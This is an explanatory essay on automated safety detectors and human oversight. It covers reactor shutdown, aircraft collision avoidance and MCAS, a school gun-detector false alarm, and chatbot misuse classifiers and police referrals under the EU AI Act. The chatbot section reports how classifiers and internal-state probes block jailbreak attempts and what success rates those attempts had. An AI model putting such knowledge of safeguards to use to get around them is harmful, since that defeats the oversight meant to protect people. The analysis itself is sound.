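| Automatic reactor shutdown | A measurement past a fixed limit | Seconds | Yes, operators can restart the reactor | The machine |
| AI anomaly detection in a reactor | Unusual patterns in plant data | Often long enough for a person to check | Depends on what the operators do | The operators |
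| Automatic ground collision avoidance | A flight path about to meet the ground | A few seconds at most | Yes, the pilot takes over again | The machine |
| Gun detector in a school | Something that looks like a gun | Perhaps a minute or two | Not once armed police confront somebody | Security staff, then police |
| Classifier that blocks a chatbot's answer | A request or answer that looks dangerous | Before the user has read the answer | Mostly, since the user loses one answer | The machine |
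| Referral of a chatbot user to the police | Signs of planned violence | Hours to months | No | The company's reviewers, then police |

### Reactors

A nuclear reactor has a protection system that shuts it down when a measurement such as power, pressure or coolant flow crosses a fixed limit. In a common design, four separate channels, each with its own sensor, measure each quantity, and the reactor shuts down if at least two of the four readings cross the limit. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The shutdown signal cuts the current to the magnets and the rods fall in within a few seconds, so a power failure shuts the reactor down too.

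Suppose each channel wrongly signals danger 1% of the time and misses a real danger 1% of the time. If the channels fail independently, the chance of a needless shutdown, which takes at least two false signals, is

1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 · 0.01 · 0.99³ ≈ 0.06%.

A missed danger takes at least three failures, and its chance is

4 · 0.01³ · 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0004%.

Voting reduces both misses and false alarms as long as the channels fail independently, whereas moving a single detector's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If a shared fault, such as a calibration mistake, disables all four channels in one of every thousand dangerous events, the chance of a miss rises about 250-fold, to about 0.1%.

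The shutdown system doesn't need to understand anything itself, because engineers know from physics why high pressure is dangerous and set the limit. Shutting down is also an appropriate response to nearly every cause of high pressure, and the main loss from an unnecessary shutdown is electricity.

But a reactor is still dangerous after a shutdown because the fuel keeps giving off heat. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and emergency pumps started by themselves. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. A control-room light went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They also misread a gauge as showing too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

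A learned detector might notice a combination of readings like that before the operators do. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), examined this use in an exercise called RegLab. Regulators, operators and technology developers worked through a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data (OECD NEA, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*). About 30 of them met in Toronto in October 2025 (OECD NEA, *AI in nuclear operations*).

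The participants concluded that where the safety stakes are high, explanations of the AI system's output are essential but not sufficient (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026). They wanted plants to keep defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to an accident. A rule-based layer or a physics model could check the AI output, or the AI system could serve as a second analysis beside conventional methods. Participants also suggested independent checks of the data and tight limits to keep the system from operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

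The experts discussed a mock safety case and tested nothing, so this is evidence of what they would accept, not of how well any detector works. Their conclusion still makes sense, because an accurate explanation of an alarm does not show that there is danger. A physics model is a better check because it does not learn from the same records as the detector, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes.

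The boundaries would be harder to get right. Software can easily detect a temperature outside the range in the training data, but it cannot detect a change in something that no sensor records.

If the AI system only adds warnings, a danger it misses leaves the plant about as safe as before, because the automatic shutdown still works. Participants also considered using the system's output to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, and for that use they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. A detector that controls nothing can still gain authority if people give up some of their safety margin because they trust it.

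### Aircraft

Many US F-16 fighter jets have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls to avoid hitting the ground. It compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*).

Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G, or eight times the normal force of gravity. His instructor knew the student could not wake up in time. A warning would not have helped, because the student could not respond to it. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled itself upright, climbed and levelled off.

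The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which account for three quarters of F-16 deaths. These figures come from the system's developer, though it is hard to explain how else an aircraft could recover while its pilot is unconscious.

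*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the designers gave preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and although a needless pull-up usually does far less harm than a crash, a system that kept interfering could cause accidents of its own. Pilots would probably also switch it off, as many people do with smoke alarms.

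A system that acts automatically can avoid false alarms more easily than one that only warns the pilot. A warning has to leave the pilot time to react. If that takes three seconds and the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, the warning has to come 300 metres higher than the last point at which an automatic pull-up would work. Pilots who know where the ground is may fly through those 300 metres often, and each time the warning would be false. An automatic system can wait until almost any pilot who was awake and aware of the ground would already have pulled up. By then the probability that the danger is real, the *p* in the threshold for acting, is close to 1. A conscious pilot can also override the pull-up.

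The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX also moved the controls without the pilots' approval. It contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing designed MCAS to push the nose down when it pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, which can make a wing lose lift. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On both flights, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots had raised it.

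A high reading could mean that the nose was too high or that the sensor was faulty, and pushing the nose down helped only in the first case. Comparing the two sensors would have shown that they disagreed, but not which one was wrong. Boeing's revised version compares them and stays inactive if they disagree strongly. It also acts only once for each high reading, and with less force than the pilots can apply against it.

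Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to recognise an unwanted movement of this kind and correct it within about four seconds. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing for not testing this assumption together with the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the pilots in the first crash did not know it existed. They could override it only if they worked out what was happening while several alarms were sounding.

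Neither system is a learned model; engineers wrote the rules and knew what each measurement was supposed to mean. The 737 MAX crashes came from letting a simple rule repeatedly take control of the aircraft based on one sensor. A learned model with the same authority would need the same precautions, and someone would also have to find out which regularity it relied on.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for AI. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, distinguishes four levels:

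- At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.
- At level 1, AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- At level 2, AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight.
- At level 3, AI operates with little or no human intervention while it runs.

These levels resemble the older stages of automation, but they depend more on what the person is doing, which can change during a flight. If the F-16's collision avoidance were an AI system, it would be at level 2 with an alert pilot and effectively at level 3 with an unconscious one, and it is most valuable when the pilot is unconscious.

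EASA published its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper lists only the first proposal.

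In June 2026, the agency also published draft guidance that covers level 3 for the first time. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says that the human user of a level 3 system may be remote or absent. The comment period ended on 12 August, and the guidance was still a draft as of September.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on a system. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal approval. This is sensible as long as the reviewer doesn't simply approve nearly everything. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, a test the 737 MAX would have failed.

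### A gun detector at a school

On 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. He had been eating crisps after football practice. Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school district's camera images for guns, had flagged him.

The system did not call the police. Omnilert's own monitoring team looked at the image first, judged that it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school district within seconds, a company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline from there:

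| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department official reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

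The review therefore worked within two minutes, but the police still came 17 minutes after it finished. The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of a later investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message on her phone, watched the video and enlarged the image, which may have made her overlook the text cancelling the alert. She noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

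Under the district's rules, the central safety office decides whether to call the police, and principals and other staff receive alerts only for awareness. But anyone who receives a picture of what looks like a student with a gun is likely to act on it, so the district had in effect given the decision to everyone who received alerts. Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages.

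In Charles County, also in Maryland, alerts go only to the security team. The district's head of school safety told the Banner that principals are not security experts and that there had been no false positives in his district. The claim about false positives is hard to assess without knowing how he defines them, since he also described sorting out alerts caused by toy weapons. Still, this arrangement would have prevented the Kenwood principal from acting on an alert that the security team had already cancelled.

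The police got less information than anyone. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers looked at the picture after the search and concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon. If they had seen the picture before drawing their guns, they might have approached differently. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the Inspector General also found that the school system loses control over alerts once the police are involved.

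Omnilert and the district both said that the system had worked. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Omnilert told CNN "the process functioned as intended". This is partly right, because the detector is meant to flag anything that might be a gun and leave the rest to people. But the process includes those people, and it ended with armed officers searching a child who had a bag of crisps.

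Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. An alert that nobody has reviewed is therefore weak evidence of danger, and one that three people have cancelled is weaker still. Sending armed officers in response to a false alert does serious harm, *C*, and some of it is permanent. The student was in therapy a month later. The harm that a quick response to a real gunman would prevent, *L*, is enormous, so the review should take only a minute or two. A review of that length is a good compromise because it removes most of the false alarms and delays a real response only slightly.

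The student's family suspected racial bias. The Inspector General found none, and according to the Banner, the software analyzes only the object, not the person's race. But a detector that isn't given a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark skin, or in the lighting at particular schools. Only a comparison of false alarm rates would show whether it does.

People can also fail to stop a real threat. Education Week (2026) reports that a student in Dallas walked through metal detectors at his school's entrance in April 2024 and later shot a classmate. The school police blamed "human error".

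### AI services

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to watch for dangerous requests, and let the classifiers act by themselves when the action is mild, such as stopping an answer before the user has read it. Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude models, reported in early 2025, mainly targeted requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

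A newer version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A probe checks the model's internal states during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which determines whether to block them. This works like a lightweight detector that refers cases to a careful human reviewer, except that the review is also automated.

Even if a classifier wrongly blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests, most of its blocks will be false alarms when dangerous requests are rare enough. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous and the classifier blocks 9 of them. It also blocks about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. This may be acceptable if a false alarm means that somebody doesn't get one answer about chemistry, but it would be unacceptable if every block led to a visit from the police.

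Companies also use milder responses than a refusal. OpenAI has sent some requests meant for its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to a less capable model because they looked like attempts at cyber misuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan, announced on 30 October 2026, for ChatGPT to share potentially dangerous information more cautiously if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI published no error rate for this. A mistaken downgrade does less harm than a mistaken refusal, but a user who isn't told about it has no reason to complain, so the company may never learn of the mistake.

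OpenAI also uses classifiers to find images of child sexual abuse. In early tests, a new classifier flagged 48% fewer images but detected the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). If the older tools flagged 100 images and 20 were abusive, the new one would flag 52 and find the same number, which would raise the positive predictive value from 20% to 38%. This saves reviewers a lot of distressing work. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both the old and new classifiers missed.

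OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. These reports far outnumber police referrals for violence. One reason may be that the image is itself evidence of a crime, while a violent conversation is only a possible sign of a future one and may come from a user who is writing a novel.

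OpenAI has people review conversations before it refers anyone to the police for planning violence. Its *Our commitment to community safety* says that automated systems may pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. According to Gizmodo's 2025 article *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, software flags a conversation, and a reviewer who finds an imminent threat to others can report the user. Reviewers can also ban an account, and the user can appeal.

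The most serious known failure of this procedure began in June 2025, when OpenAI's software flagged an account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). They banned it but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

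O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning, which was the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, and a user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened a second account, so the ban had not kept her off ChatGPT.

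The detector was right in this case, and there were eight months to act. More time to decide did not help because the reviewers were looking for imminent danger, which this was not. They may have applied their rule correctly.

It is hard to tell whether the new rule is better. It would have caught this account, but so would any sufficiently low threshold, so this does not show that the rule separates dangerous users from the rest. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If it had 300 million and the procedure wrongly referred one in 100,000, the police would receive 3,000 reports about harmless people.

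OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans to report regularly from early 2027. To judge its threshold for referring users, outsiders would need to know how many referrals were justified and, ideally, what happened to the flagged users it did not refer.

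At least one referral seems to have been justified. Park (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that a man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT of a plan to kill his former girlfriend, including where he would wait for her. OpenAI's reviewers reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty. His lawyer said the man did not own the guns he had claimed to have, so nobody can be sure what he would have done.

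Anthropic has made similar reports. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

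For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. Suppose each reviewer confirms 90% of true matches and 5% of false ones, like the careful reviewer in the earlier example. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 0.25% of false matches, but also only 81% of true ones. If they look at the same misleading picture, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer adds much less.

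These duties have not taken effect yet. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and parts of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, so requirements like those in Article 14 would apply to them through EASA's proposal of November 2025.

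In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that the Act asserts that oversight is effective without giving evidence or clearly defining what oversight requires, which leaves standards bodies to define it. They distinguish control, which prevents failures before or while a system runs, from oversight, which mostly detects failures or corrects them afterwards. Oversight prevents harm only if it triggers some form of control in time. At Kenwood, the reviewers detected the mistake almost immediately, but their cancellation did not stop the principal or the police.

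On a fair reading, Article 14 requires companies to build systems that people can effectively oversee, not just to add a person, and Boeing's four-second assumption would be a poor way to meet that requirement. But some systems may be impossible to oversee in this sense, because they are too fast or nobody understands them well enough, and a legal duty does not change that. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which works far too quickly for a person to supervise. Engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance, much as they do with a reactor's shutdown system.

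Manheim and Homewood also distinguish two reasons reviewers miss mistakes. A second reviewer may catch what a tired or careless one missed, but further review does not help if the reviewers lack the understanding needed to recognise a certain kind of failure. The dozen people who looked at the Tumbler Ridge account may have been in this position, since a thirteenth using the same criteria would probably have changed nothing.

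In 2022, Ben Green, a public policy researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A school district could do this for a gun detector by telling the police about the exercise, sending known false alerts through the whole chain, and checking whether each cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.
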